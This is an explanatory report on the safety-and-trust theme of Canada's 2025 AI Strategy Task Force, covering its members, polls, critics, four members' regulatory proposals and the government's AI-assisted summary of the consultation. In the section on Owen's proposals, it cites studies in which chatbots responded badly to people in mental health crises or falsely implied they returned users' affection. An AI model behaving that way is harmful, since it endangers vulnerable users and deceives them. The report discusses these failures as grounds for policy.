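# Safe AI systems and public trust: a theme of Canada's 2025 AI Strategy Task Force

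## The theme's members, questions and timetable

In September 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for artificial intelligence (AI), set up the AI Strategy Task Force, a temporary group of outside advisers, to help the federal government write a new national AI strategy. The group grew from 26 members to 28 within weeks, and the government divided them among eight themes. It assigned Mary Wells, Joelle Pineau, Taylor Owen and Doyin Adeyemi to "Building safe AI systems and public trust in AI" (the safety theme). They wrote individual reports and made no joint recommendations. The government published the reports in February 2026 and the strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that ran the consultation, says the task force has since completed its mandate.

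Canada adopted the world's first national AI strategy in 2017 and updated it in 2022. *Canada launches a new task force to update its AI strategy* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that the early money went to science, with $125 million for the research organisation CIFAR and three AI institutes. A renewal in 2021 added $443.8 million, part of it for commercialisation. Solomon wanted the next version to get AI into wide use, and he treated public trust as a condition of that. In June, in his first speech as minister, he promised less emphasis on warnings and rules and more on economic benefit (The Canadian Press, *New AI minister says Canada won’t ‘over-index’ on AI regulation*, 2025). He listed trust among his four priorities, along with scaling up the industry, adoption and sovereignty. In September he said that "Canadians aren't going to embrace AI if they fear deepfakes" (Global News, *Ottawa planning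 ‘refreshed’ AI strategy, minister says*, 2025). That is a narrower reason for caring about trust than protecting people from harm, although Solomon also said that regulation should stop AI from hurting people.

### Three proposed laws that lapsed

The members had unusually wide scope because three proposed laws on related subjects had failed. The Governor General ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025 at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request, and every unfinished bill lapsed, as the law firm Blakes (2025) explained.

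The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the AI part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. According to *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), the Act would have required those responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output. The Act would also have let a minister order an organisation to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

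The Consumer Privacy Protection Act, in the same bill, would have replaced the private-sector privacy rules that Parliament adopted in 2000. It would have given people the right to have their data erased and to get an explanation of automated decisions. ISED's *Bill C-27 summary* also lists new powers for the Privacy Commissioner to issue orders, and fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

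The Online Harms Act, proposed in Bill C-63 in February 2024, dealt with social media. It would have required platforms to act responsibly, protect children, and remove intimate images shared without consent and material that sexually victimises children, according to the Government of Canada's *Proposed Bill to address Online Harms*. A new Digital Safety Commission would have enforced these duties. In June 2026, the government tabled a successor, Bill C-34, which also covers AI chatbots, according to the legal blog privacylawyer (2026).

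ISED's summary of AIDA had also presented the act as a way to strengthen Canadians' trust in AI. According to Hemmadi's *Liberals won’t reintroduce old AI law but will address copyright issues* (2025), businesses called the act vague and said it would hinder innovation, while digital rights advocates wanted stronger enforcement and more consultation. Solomon told Hemmadi in June 2025 that he would not bring AIDA back wholesale but might revive parts of it, and that Canada could neither regulate alone nor go without regulation. By September he was presenting privacy reform, with protections for children and against deepfakes, as the government's answer to public worry. In the meantime, Ottawa's main instrument for companies was a voluntary code of conduct on generative AI, which had 46 signatories according to the Government of Canada's *Ministers Joly and Solomon meet the future of AI* (2025).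 The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a separate federal body, had existed since November 2024.

### A thirty-day sprint

Solomon announced the task force on 24 September 2025 at All In, an AI conference in Montreal, and named its members in Toronto two days later. They had 30 days to consult their networks and were to report in November. The public could respond to an online consultation from 1 to 31 October. Solomon promised the finished strategy before the end of the year, almost two years ahead of schedule.

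Only the October dates in the timetable were met. According to BetaKit, a technology news site, Owen's research centre put his report online on 22 January 2026, and the government released all the reports, with its own summary, on 4 February. The 28 members produced 32 reports because some wrote more than one, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*. The strategy came out about five months after the end of 2025.

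ISED's *AI Strategy Taskforce* lists eight themes: research and talent, adoption across industry and governments, commercialization of AI, scaling Canadian champions and attracting investment, safe AI systems and public trust, education and skills, infrastructure, and security.

### The four members

Wells is dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo. Pender (2025) reported in *Tech adoption ‘moves at the speed of trust,’ Dean Wells says* that the appointment was partly due to the university's TRuST network. Waterloo created the network in response to the rise of anti-vaccine sentiment and medical disinformation after the pandemic, and it holds public lectures on subjects such as the safety of genetically modified crops. Wells therefore came to AI through the wider question of why people believe or disbelieve scientists and engineers.

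Pineau is chief AI officer of Cohere, a Toronto company that develops generative AI, and used to head AI research at Meta (Digital Journal, *Canada launches AI Task Force with 30-day sprint for national strategy*). She brought the group first-hand knowledge of building large AI systems. She also had an interest in the outcome, because Cohere had signed an agreement with Ottawa the month before to work on AI in the public service, and Solomon had named it as a company the government meant to champion.

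Owen is the founding director of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University, which studies topics such as the spread of conspiracy theories online and, more recently, public attitudes to chatbots. Adeyemi was studying for a joint law and business degree at the University of Toronto and was an 1834 Fellow, a member of a policy and leadership programme for young Black Canadians.

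Adeyemi was not on the original list. The University of Waterloo's *Dean Mary Wells named to high-profile task force on AI* (2025) describes a safety group of three within a task force of 26. A 27th member, Sarah Ryan of the Canadian Union of Public Employees, had joined by early October. None of the 27 was Black. Gideon Christian, a University of Calgary law professor who studies racial bias in AI, wrote in Policy Options (2025) that he asked the minister's office about this and learned that no member had confirmed identifying as Black. On 15 October, 60 Black academics and professionals, including Christian, sent an open letter to Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney. They argued that the task force should include Black experts because facial recognition, predictive policing and hiring software often harm Black people.

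The government added Adeyemi the same day, according to *‘A clear act of tokenism’* in CBA National, the Canadian Bar Association's magazine. The headline is Christian's description of the appointment. He wrote that he did not object to a student's presence, but that the letter had asked for expertise and many established Black researchers were available. He then declined to make a submission to the consultation. The timing strongly suggests that the appointment was connected to the protest, though neither account gives the government's reason for choosing Adeyemi. Adeyemi, the safety theme's newest member, joined when about half of the 30 days had passed.

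Some of the task force's safety expertise was in the separate security group, where Sam Ramadori served with Shelly Bruce, a fellow at a governance think tank. Ramadori runs LawZero, the safe-AI organisation that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launched.

### What the questions took for granted

Solomon gave the members five pages of guiding questions, which the public consultation also used. Annex A of ISED's Summary of Inputs, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), lists three questions for the safety theme, two of them with a follow-up.

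1. How can Canada "build public trust" in AI and deal with its risks at the same time, and which steps matter most for building confidence?
2. Which "frameworks, standards, regulations and norms" would make AI products in Canada trustworthy and their deployment responsible?
3. How can Canada "proactively engage citizens and businesses" so as to promote responsible use of AI and trust in its governance, and who should lead which efforts?

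The opening question assumes that trust can grow while the risks are still being dealt with. Trust in cars and aircraft grew this way, and perhaps trust in AI can too. But the wording leaves little room for the view that people are right to distrust current AI systems. Someone who holds that view would want the risks reduced first, and would consider any earlier rise in trust a failure.

Question 2 is the closest to a question about law. It lists regulation third among four instruments and leaves open whether any of them should be compulsory, as AIDA's duties would have been. It also treats trustworthiness as a quality of products and of how people deploy them, so it doesn't easily cover objections to AI that have little to do with whether a product works properly, such as lost jobs or data centres' electricity use.

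The last question is about how to "engage" the public in support of a goal already chosen. The public was to trust the governance of AI when Canada had no AI statute and its main AI bill had just died. The follow-up question is more useful because it leaves open whether government is the right messenger for some of this work.

The theme was broad, so each member was free to define it. In *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, Owen cites this breadth as the reason for focusing on democratic governance.

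### What the polls measured

Much of the evidence that Canadians distrust AI came from two companies. The consulting firm KPMG (2025) worked with the University of Melbourne on a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including 1,025 in Canada. HRD Canada reported in *AI* that Canada ranked 44th in AI training and literacy and 42nd in trust. A separate KPMG (2025) report on the Canadian answers found that 34% of respondents were willing to trust AI and that they had the most confidence in universities and research bodies. KPMG's *The state of AI trust and literacy in Canada* (2025) describes the measure as willingness to rely on information that AI generates, which is only one thing a person might mean by trust.

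The telecommunications company TELUS (2025) surveyed over 5,500 people for a June 2025 report and found that 80% of Canadians had used AI in the past year, and that confidence in AI decisions nearly doubled when a human supervised them. The polling firm Leger ran the company's next survey in September 2025, with 5,487 Canadians from online panels (TELUS, 2026). Figures credited to TELUS and to Leger can therefore come from the same survey. TELUS states that the sample was representative by age, gender and region, with extra respondents from under-represented communities. Two in five respondents said they could confidently explain AI's benefits and limitations, HRD Canada noted in *Workers' trust in AI*.

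Samples of this size are good enough to show that distrust is common. A random sample of 1,025 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and no plausible error turns 34% into a majority. They are much weaker on causes. KPMG's Canadian chief executive, Benjie Thomas, said that low literacy keeps Canadians from trusting AI and that this holds back adoption. A survey taken at one moment cannot establish either step: people may learn about AI because they already trust it, or avoid it for reasons that no course would change. The two companies' figures also sit awkwardly with the minister's premise. If 80% of people have used a technology that 34% are willing to trust, a good deal of adoption has gone ahead without trust. (The surveys asked different people different things, and trying a chatbot is a long way from letting AI run a payroll, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

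The sponsor's interests can also shape the conclusions drawn from a poll. KPMG advises companies on AI and Telus sells AI computing, so both have reason to treat distrust as an obstacle. Owen's centre later surveyed 1,454 Canadians and reached a different conclusion. Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots*, found that over 70% were concerned about each major chatbot risk on their list, including 81% for misinformation, and took this as a mandate for compulsory rules. But people readily express concern about dangers listed in a questionnaire, and these figures do not show what they would give up to avoid them. A poll of attitudes cannot settle whether AI systems deserve more trust than they get, regardless of who pays for it.

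### Objections to the process

Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, criticized the task force within days of its launch in *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy*. Scassa argued that the membership leaned towards rapid adoption, with few specialists in ethics or social science and only three of the 26 members on the safety theme. Scassa also argued that the government already had its strategy and wanted support for it. Scassa thought that asking members to consult their networks sounded like "insider networking", which would favour familiar voices and leave few records obtainable under access-to-information law.

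The complaint about industry weight is partly right. On ISED's final list, 11 of the 28 members have posts at companies and seven are academics, so business was the largest group but not a majority. Business had less weight in the safety theme, where Pineau was the only company executive. That theme was similar in size to the others, which all had three or four members. The emphasis on industry came from the choice of themes, since adoption, commercialization and scaling up companies had ten members between them.

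Others shared parts of the criticism. Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, welcomed the urgency but thought industry was over-represented, according to a Canadian Press report that CKOM carried on 7 October. A coalition from the cultural sector told a parliamentary committee it was disappointed to have no seat. Solomon's spokesperson replied that the task force had "a diverse group of folks from across Canada as well as across sectors". Solomon had already described the sprint as "open to everyone", in a post that Global Government Forum quoted in *Canada opens consultation on next national AI strategy*. Neither statement addresses the fields of expertise that Scassa had listed as missing.

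Some civil society groups went further and refused to take part. Their letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), is dated 6 November, six days after the consultation closed. The signatories demanded an extension to 2 February 2026, a more representative task force and a new questionnaire, because they found the existing one leading and too concerned with business. They also cited polls in which between half and 85% of people in Canada saw AI as a threat, wanted regulation or worried about its effects, but this range combines three different attitudes and gives little information about any one of them. A second open letter, *Canada’s AI—Our Voices, Our Future*, was milder and asked the government to include civil society in the work.

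The public's deadline was not extended. In a later post, *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa took the February publication of the task force reports as proof that the timetable had been unrealistic, and pointed out that short deadlines favour people with time and money. The publication date alone does not show when the members finished, since the department also had to analyse what it received. More than 11,300 people responded in October, a record for ISED, but the small organisations Scassa had in mind may still have been missing. Scassa gave the department credit for publishing the individual reports and the raw consultation data, which addressed part of the worry about secrecy, though the members' conversations with their networks remain private.

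The groups behind the boycott set up their own People's Consultation on AI, which took submissions until 15 March 2026, more than a month after ISED published its summary.

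## What the four members recommended

All four members of the safety theme wanted more openness about where and how AI is used, but they differed over law. Taylor Owen wanted Parliament to revive two lapsed bills and extend them to AI. Mary Wells wanted risk tiers, with outright bans in the highest tier. Joelle Pineau preferred to have departments apply existing laws. Doyin Adeyemi wanted new prohibitions and a new commission to monitor them.

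*Carney’s haste may make bad AI policy* (Patriquin, 2025) reports that the government told members in a briefing to write five to seven pages. The memos are therefore closer to lists of proposals than to detailed designs. Owen's is a partial exception, because its footnotes tie most proposals to sections of a Canadian bill or a foreign law. The details given for Wells, Pineau and Adeyemi come from press and university accounts of their memos.

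### Owen's two amended bills

Owen, writing with his colleague Helen Hayes, set three priorities. Citizen safety means protecting people from preventable harm. Information ecosystem integrity means people can find reliable information and can tell when content is AI-generated. Democratic legitimacy means people can contest automated decisions, control their data and have a say in the rules.

Most of Owen's proposals would go into amended versions of the Online Harms Act and the Consumer Privacy Protection Act. He argued that Canada did not need a general AI law like AIDA, at least at first, and could move faster with text that officials had already drafted. He accepted that the two acts might eventually fall short. By then the government would have some experience regulating AI, and time to consult the public on a separate law.

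The main enforcer would be the Digital Safety Commission from Bill C-63, which Owen would put in charge of both social media and consumer-facing AI. It would have three main powers:

- **Data access.** It could make companies open their data, including to accredited researchers.
- **Algorithmic audits.** It could examine how a company's systems work. The European Union makes very large platforms hire independent auditors, and Owen suggested that in Canada the Commission could do the job itself.
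- **Enforcement.** It could issue orders, impose penalties and require a plan to correct the problem.

AI companies would owe the three duties that C-63 had set for social media. The duty to act responsibly would require them to assess and reduce systemic risks before and after releasing a product, and Owen would add fraud and scams to the harms they must reduce. The other two duties are to protect children and to remove sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

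The duty to remove images does not fit AI image generators well. C-63 gave platforms 24 hours to take down such an image after identifying it, but a generator can make a similar picture for the next person who asks. Owen says companies should have to update their models as well as remove content. A regulator would have to test a model many times to learn whether an update worked, while anyone can check whether a post is gone. The audit power therefore matters more for AI than it did for social media.

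For children, Owen proposed impact assessments built around the child's best interests, high-privacy settings by default and crisis protocols for chatbots. The protocols follow California's Senate Bill 243, which requires chatbot companies to maintain a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services when needed. He cited studies in which chatbots responded badly to people in a mental health crisis or gave them the false impression that the chatbots returned their affection.

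The recommendations on information would require companies to label AI-generated content visibly, embed a watermark and a machine-readable record of its origin, and disclose their sources, including training data. Owen put these rules in the privacy act, which is an odd place for them because a fake video of a politician has little to do with how a company handles its customers' personal data. He accepted that they could go in the transparency section of the Online Harms Act instead. His concern with elections came from experience. His team at McGill identified thousands of fake videos during the 2025 federal campaign, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Federal strategy on AI expected within weeks* (2026), which retold a Globe and Mail report.

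He also wanted companies to keep inventories of what goes into and comes out of their AI systems, and to let researchers study chatbot use through secure facilities that protect confidential data. Outsiders could then check what companies report about themselves. His ideas for supporting journalism were vaguer, and he acknowledged that policy in that area was less developed.

Owen proposed an AI and Digital Safety Ombudsperson within the Commission to receive and investigate complaints from people who have been harmed. The privacy act would require a human to review consequential automated decisions. Bill C-27 would have given people an explanation of such decisions; human review goes further if the reviewer has the time and authority to overturn them. People could also have their data deleted or moved to a competitor. Standing citizens' assemblies could advise on policy.

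### Can institutions supply the missing trust?

Owen justified this programme by arguing that technical fixes may fail to make AI trustworthy, or may succeed without convincing the public. In either case, he wrote, "trust must instead be built in the democratic infrastructure that governs AI". People could then rely on a company without having to understand its technology, because somebody could hold it to account.

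The argument is strongest when a system is safe but the public cannot tell. Airline passengers cannot inspect the aircraft, and they fly partly because they believe an authority would ground a dangerous one. An auditor with access to a company's data could offer chatbot users similar reassurance.

The claim is weaker when the technical fixes have failed, because supervision does not make an unreliable system reliable. A competent regulator would find and publish the faults, and might order the product off the market, so trust in AI could well fall. That would be good for the public, but Solomon asked how to build trust. The claim still holds if it is about deserved trust, since a good regulator would give people better reason to trust the products that stayed on sale.

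Even that version needs a regulator that has enough expertise and that the public trusts. Owen stressed that global technology firms have more technical capacity and information than national governments. A regulator with the legal right to audit a model also needs people who know how to do it, and his report gives no staffing or budget for the Commission.

Owen also cited surveys in which 88% of Canadians supported stronger governance of AI and 85% wanted government oversight. These figures show that people want rules, but not that rules would make them trust AI more. To test that, researchers would have to measure trust before and after a law took effect, or compare similar countries with and without one. Owen's statement that trust will stay low without oversight is plausible but unproven. Much of his programme does not depend on this claim, though. A protocol that stops a chatbot from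 encouraging a suicide is worth having even if it does not increase trust.

### Wells's red lines

Wells proposed sorting AI into risk tiers based on "effects on people rather than the underlying technology", as the University of Waterloo's *Don’t let kids use risky AI models, Dean Wells urges government* (2026) put it. The same model could then fall into different tiers depending on its use. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force* says that she gave the EU AI Act as an example. That law classifies risk as minimal, limited, high or unacceptable. Wells would draw "red lines" where a risk is too severe, and too poorly understood, for anyone to deploy the system.

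For example, she would ban people under 18 from using companion models that try to form an emotional bond or that are manipulative or addictive by design. She would also ban anyone from deploying a system that deliberately deceives users into thinking they are talking to a human. Chatbots would have to identify themselves, and AI-generated media would carry visible watermarks or other identifiers.

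The companion ban would be hard to apply. Teenagers can treat a chatbot as a friend even if the company doesn't market it as one, so the government would have to decide whether the ban depended on the company's intentions or on how people used the product. It would also need a way to check ages, which usually means collecting information from adults too. The published accounts don't cover how Wells would deal with either problem.

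Wells also wanted people to have the right to know whether a commercial AI system had been trained on their data or was accessing it, and to withdraw permission for further access. Withdrawing permission works well when a system looks up a person's records, but it does much less once a model has been trained on them, because removing one person's contribution from a trained model is difficult.

For "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, she would require a human in the loop wherever the work is mission-critical. *Canada’s AI task force is split* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that she also recommends compulsory ethics and bias training for developers, policymakers and public servants, and would have firms maintain codes of practice and audit documentation. Investigators could examine the audit records after an accident. Compulsory training would do little, however, if a company's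 managers still rewarded speed over caution.

Wells called government procurement "a powerful lever". Without waiting for an AI act, Ottawa could change its contracting process to favour suppliers that met ethics and safety criteria. This would have less influence on companies that don't sell to the government, which may include the makers of the companion apps she wanted to keep from children.

She also proposed an independent regulator, ombudsman or commissioner to monitor the government's own use of AI. This would help because a government that wants to adopt AI quickly has a conflict of interest in judging whether it is doing so safely. In an October interview with Pender, while the task force was still at work, Wells had argued for a sector-by-sector approach and a closed "sandbox" where developers could test new systems before releasing them. Sector rules can operate within common red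 lines, so the two positions are compatible.

### Pineau's measurable harms

Pineau's first recommendation, Hemmadi reported, was that Canada develop a shared "taxonomy of risks" limited to observable, measurable harms that cause material damage to people or organizations. Physical harms would include self-harm encouraged by a chatbot, and non-physical harms would include defamation or a breach of intellectual property rights. The government could then issue guidelines on how developers and users should evaluate and report these risks.

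A regulator can enforce a rule more fairly when everyone agrees on how to measure a breach. But some harms can be measured only after many people have suffered them. Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops slowly, and a dangerous AI ability that no one has yet misused has caused no damage to measure. How well Pineau's list covered such harms would depend largely on whether it counted safety test results as measurements, or only injuries that had already happened.

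She recommended working out where AI fits into existing laws and setting specific rules for each sector, much as Britain has left AI to its industry regulators. A new central unit would coordinate the departments. Ottawa had created an AI secretariat in July 2024 and later moved it to ISED to support Solomon, so this part of her proposal was a stronger version of an existing body. Her plan draws on people who already know fields such as banking or medicine, but it offers less for products outside any established sector, such as companion chatbots.

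Pineau also supported a public register of AI in government, arguing that visibility would increase trust. Several members outside the safety theme wanted one too, and the Treasury Board Secretariat had recently launched a first version as a spreadsheet.

Two further proposals would widen access to the data and technology used to build AI. "Data trusts" would let others use Canadians' private data, such as medical records, consumer habits and creative works, under controlled conditions. Support for open-source technology, which anyone can inspect and adapt, would help "break the monopoly of AI". But open models are harder to keep safe, because a developer cannot recall or correct copies that people have already downloaded. Owen's requirement to update harmful models would therefore be hard to apply.

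Pineau's strongest language concerned public opinion. In the passage BetaKit quoted, she wrote that Canada must "aggressively tackle the negative public sentiment" about AI or face a backlash in which many of the investments would be lost. This is plausible, because voters who dislike AI can press politicians to block data centres or cancel government projects, and companies cannot easily recover money they have already spent. But in this warning she treats public hostility mainly as a threat to investment. A government could respond by correcting what people object to or by running a publicity campaign, and only correction would help someone whom an AI system had harmed. Her register and reporting guidelines are closer to correction.

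Her position at Cohere gives her a stake in these proposals, because the company stands to gain from faster government adoption, access to more data and rules that avoid a new AI statute. Cohere was to receive up to $240 million in federal money towards a $725 million computing project, according to ISED's *Strategic Response Fund*. In June 2026 she told BNN Bloomberg (2026) that the government's spending on transforming the public service would be "an important business for us in coming years", adding that contracts would be competitive and that demand from commercial customers was healthy. This does not make her proposals wrong, and a public register would expose Cohere's own government work to scrutiny. But it is a reason to look for support for the backlash forecast from somebody with less at stake.

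### Adeyemi's bans and equity commission

Adeyemi paid particular attention to the government's own use of AI. She proposed a comprehensive audit of where it used AI systems, which high-risk uses lacked safeguards and how the systems affected equality. Unlike a register, which only lists tools, the audit would also examine whether any of them treated one group worse than another.

She also wanted "no go areas" modelled on the EU AI Act. Hemmadi gives two examples, real-time biometric surveillance and systems that judge guilt. Both could give the authorities great power over people who never chose to use the product, so a warning label or consent form would not protect them. Such bans are also simpler to enforce than a duty to reduce risk, though a government would still have to define exceptions, such as a search for a missing child.

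An AI equity commission would carry out audits and monitor compliance with the bans. Its members would include people with legal, civil rights and technical backgrounds, and members of Black, Indigenous and other racialized communities. The proposal took up a concern that Black academics and professionals had raised in an open letter before her appointment. Press accounts don't mention a power to fine, and without some penalty the commission would depend on publicity or other agencies to enforce the bans.

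Adeyemi wanted a chatbot law for children similar to SB 243. Chatbots would have to remind minors that they were talking to an AI, and companies would need protocols for mental health incidents. She cited a "unique risk of emotional dependency and parasocial bonding" (one-sided attachment). Like Owen, she would require platforms to assess the risks to minors, share the results and remove harmful content involving minors.

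### Where the four differ

| Member | New or existing law | Who enforces | What is banned | Who is protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | Two lapsed bills, amended; no general AI law at first | Digital Safety Commission, with an ombudsperson | Child sexual abuse material; intimate images shared without consent | Users of social media and consumer AI, especially children |
| Wells | New framework of risk tiers | Independent watchdog for government use; none reported for companies | Emotional or manipulative companions for under-18s; bots that pose as humans; uses beyond the red lines | People affected by AI, especially minors |
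| Pineau | Existing laws, with sector rules | Departments, with a central coordinating unit | No bans reported | People and organizations that suffer measurable harm |
| Adeyemi | New bans and a chatbot law | AI equity commission | Unacceptable uses, such as real-time biometric surveillance | Racialized communities and minors |

The recommendations differ most in practice on teenagers' use of companion chatbots. Wells would bar under-18s from products designed to create an emotional bond, while Adeyemi and Owen would regulate how chatbots interact with minors. A reminder that the chatbot is a machine is easy to add and check, but someone can know this and still become attached. Wells's ban is the better choice if the main danger is dependency, but crisis protocols are better if it is the rare emergency, because they would also cover general-purpose chatbots, which a ban on companions would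 miss.

Each of the four proposed at least one new public body. David Naylor of the University of Toronto, who served under another theme, advised against creating any new AI agencies and suggested a temporary group to study other countries' plans. His advice has some merit when the four proposals are taken together, because a complaint about a biased chatbot could end up with several offices. Owen recognized part of this problem and proposed a single institution for social media and consumer AI, with powers to share data with the Privacy Commissioner and the Competition Bureau.

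### The dispute over new laws

The most direct opposition to legislation came from Daniel Debow and Benjamin Bergen, both outside the safety theme. Debow chairs Build Canada, a technology group, and Bergen was then president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, which lobbies for growing firms.

Debow argued that new rules could stifle adoption and that Ottawa should apply the privacy, security and other laws it already had. He opposed any revival of AIDA. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Build Canada’s Debow calls for no new regulations* that if the government had to change the rules, Debow wanted the changes within six months. Bergen argued that it was too late for Canadian rules to shape the most advanced models and too early to regulate applications that did not yet exist. A long legislative process would meanwhile leave companies unsure of their obligations.

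AIDA's history supports Bergen on uncertainty, because companies spent two and a half years preparing for a law that never passed. But his argument about timing leaves out the products already on sale, which worried Owen and Adeyemi most. Canadian teenagers were using chatbots in 2025, and Ottawa could require a crisis protocol from a company serving Canadian customers without influencing how a foreign laboratory trained its next model.

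Debow's reliance on existing law is a stronger challenge, because some harms, such as fraud, are already illegal whether or not AI is involved. Owen replied that AI companies bear little legal responsibility for the risks they create, and that voluntary ethics frameworks were not enough. A court may be able to apply existing law to defamation. But if a chatbot fosters dependency in a 14-year-old, a parent would struggle to name the rule the company had broken, and a lawsuit would in any case come after the harm.

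The accounts of Debow's and Bergen's memos include no estimate of how much adoption a chatbot or labelling law would prevent, and Owen doesn't estimate what compliance would cost a small company. On the narrower question of protecting children from products already in use, the case for legislating is stronger, because the harm is specific and California had already written a law that Canada could adapt. The case for a broad new regime covering every use of AI is weaker, and Owen did not argue for one. His plan to reuse drafted bills also partly met Debow's demand for speed.

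Other members sought a middle course. Olivier Blais, co-founder of the consultancy Moov AI, proposed a voluntary "Canadian AI trust label", Hemmadi reported. Generative tools could earn it by being secure and explainable and by keeping people in charge. A label can help careful companies stand out, but it would do little about the products Owen and Adeyemi had in mind, because careless companies would not have to apply.

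### Little on catastrophic risk

Owen's report does not discuss catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of a system or someone using one to build a weapon that could cause mass casualties. His "systemic risks" are mostly harms to users and to public debate. The closest he comes is a footnote citing the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The published accounts of the other three memos mention no proposal on the subject.

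Their frameworks would still treat catastrophic risk differently. Wells's red lines could cover it, because she would forbid deployment where a danger is severe and poorly understood. Pineau's taxonomy might leave it out until somebody could measure it. Owen's Commission would supervise products that consumers use, so it might not cover a dangerous model that a developer runs only inside its own laboratory.

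## What the government reported and what it adopted

ISED had about three months after the public consultation ended to review 64,600 answers to 26 questions, from more than 11,300 participants, along with the 32 task force reports. It used AI for much of the reading before releasing its Summary of Inputs in February 2026.

### How ISED used AI to read the submissions

ISED ran the answers through SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment. It also built a "classification pipeline" from four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models sorted the answers into themes and subthemes, and human reviewers checked the results at several stages. ISED analysed the task force reports the same way, and it copied or paraphrased some of the models' text in the published summary. Pineau works for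 Cohere, so her employer's model helped to analyse her report and those of members who disagreed with her, though nothing suggests that this changed the result.

ISED stated that the system had "at least a 90% success rate in categorizing responses into specific intents", where an intent is roughly the point a respondent was making. If someone wrote that companies should keep companion chatbots away from children, filing the answer under child safety would presumably count as a success, and filing it under education would count as a failure.

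If the error rate applied to every answer, as many as 6,500 could be in the wrong category. That would matter little for a theme that thousands of people raised, but a few dozen misfiled answers could make a rare theme disappear. ISED seems to have known about this problem, since outside researchers advised it on using the task force reports to look for minority opinions.

The 90% figure covers only the sorting of answers into categories. A person or a model then had to summarize those categories, and a summary can omit a common demand even if every answer was sorted correctly. According to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, ISED did not explain how it defined success or which prompts it used. ISED also gave no counts. For example, it wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, but did not say how many did.

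Better sorting could not have made the respondents typical of Canadians either, because people chose whether to take part. Of the 1,860 who named a sector, 35% worked in technology. Of the 3,146 who answered the question about age, four were under 18.

### The two passages on safety

ISED reported that members of the public who responded on the safety theme wanted risk-based certification standards, independent audits, clear disclosure of AI use, and oversight bodies. They worried about bias, privacy, jobs and the environmental impact of AI infrastructure. Many were strongly sceptical of generative AI and demanded "strict regulation" with penalties for breaking the rules.

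The passage on the task force reports is milder. It lists "transparent dashboards, trust labels, and independent auditing platforms" as ways to monitor AI. It then mentions ethical safeguards and "streamlined regulatory frameworks" that would include tiered risk assessments, secure data sharing and standards for privacy and cybersecurity. The rest is mostly about public awareness campaigns, learning hubs and AI literacy.

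Some of this matches what the four members wrote. Wells proposed risk tiers, and secure data sharing resembles Pineau's data trusts. Olivier Blais, who served under the adoption theme, proposed the trust label, so ISED evidently drew on more than the four safety reports. But the passage leaves out Owen's Digital Safety Commission, Wells's watchdog, Adeyemi's equity commission and every ban that Wells and Adeyemi proposed. Neither passage mentions children, although Owen, Wells and Adeyemi all wanted new protections for them.

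These omissions go beyond the detail that a short summary of 32 reports has to lose, because they change the advice itself. A regulator can order a company to fix a problem that a dashboard only lets people see, and that difference was central to Owen's report. One sentence saying that some members wanted new regulators and others opposed them would have been enough.

### Did the summary hide disagreement?

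Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thought ISED's summary softened disagreements among task force members. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, he described asking ChatGPT and Perplexity to identify the major themes and areas of disagreement in all 32 reports, then comparing their answers with the summary. Their answers described a split over regulation, with some members wanting to move quickly and others warning that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. ISED had presented trust as a shared goal. Geist found similar softening on slow government procurement and companies' access to capital.

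In his test, he asked the chatbots about disagreement, and the difference in instructions alone could explain much of the contrast with ISED's version. He gave no count of members on each side. The ChatGPT summary he published, *Synthesis of Common Themes Across 32 AI Task Force Submissions*, also understates the dispute. It describes a disagreement about "sequencing" rather than opposition to regulation, which doesn't fit Daniel Debow's call for no new rules.

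The reports, which anyone can check, still support Geist's charge. Owen wanted two new acts and a regulator, while Debow wanted Ottawa to rely on existing laws. Jaxson Khan, a former ISED policy adviser who looked through some of the reports, wrote on LinkedIn that the "diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not". It is harder to show that anyone meant to hide the conflict, because a system for finding common themes will tend to produce agreement even if nobody wants it to.

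Scassa pointed out that people spin consultations without AI too, but that a technical-sounding method can make the result look more objective than it is. Scassa also noted that calls for regulation and accountability recur throughout the summary, while its conclusion describes a consensus on transparency, certification, audits and literacy. Scassa argued that such tools amount to little more than self-regulation without a legal framework, and called this a "rather convenient consensus", close to where the government was probably already heading. The conclusion does still include some tougher law, since it mentions "strict liability laws" under security.

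Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, focused on the method in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, complaining that ISED had not disclosed its classification criteria or explained why it needed four models. Respondents could not opt out of having language models process their answers. Three of the four models came from American companies, and ISED did not specify whether any personal data had left Canada. It had removed names from the published data, but some answers still described the writer's job and employer. ISED called the pipeline "internal", which could mean that it ran the models on its own computers or only that its staff had built the system. This ambiguity is awkward because the government is promising AI under Canadian control.

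ISED had anticipated a little of this criticism. It wrote in the summary that its method followed the Treasury Board's guidance on responsible AI and warned that its conclusions did not give "a granular view" of the consultation. Its better defence is that it promptly published the task force reports and the raw public data, without which Geist could not have made his comparison. Scassa argued that publishing this material should become standard practice.

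### Pillar 1 of AI for All

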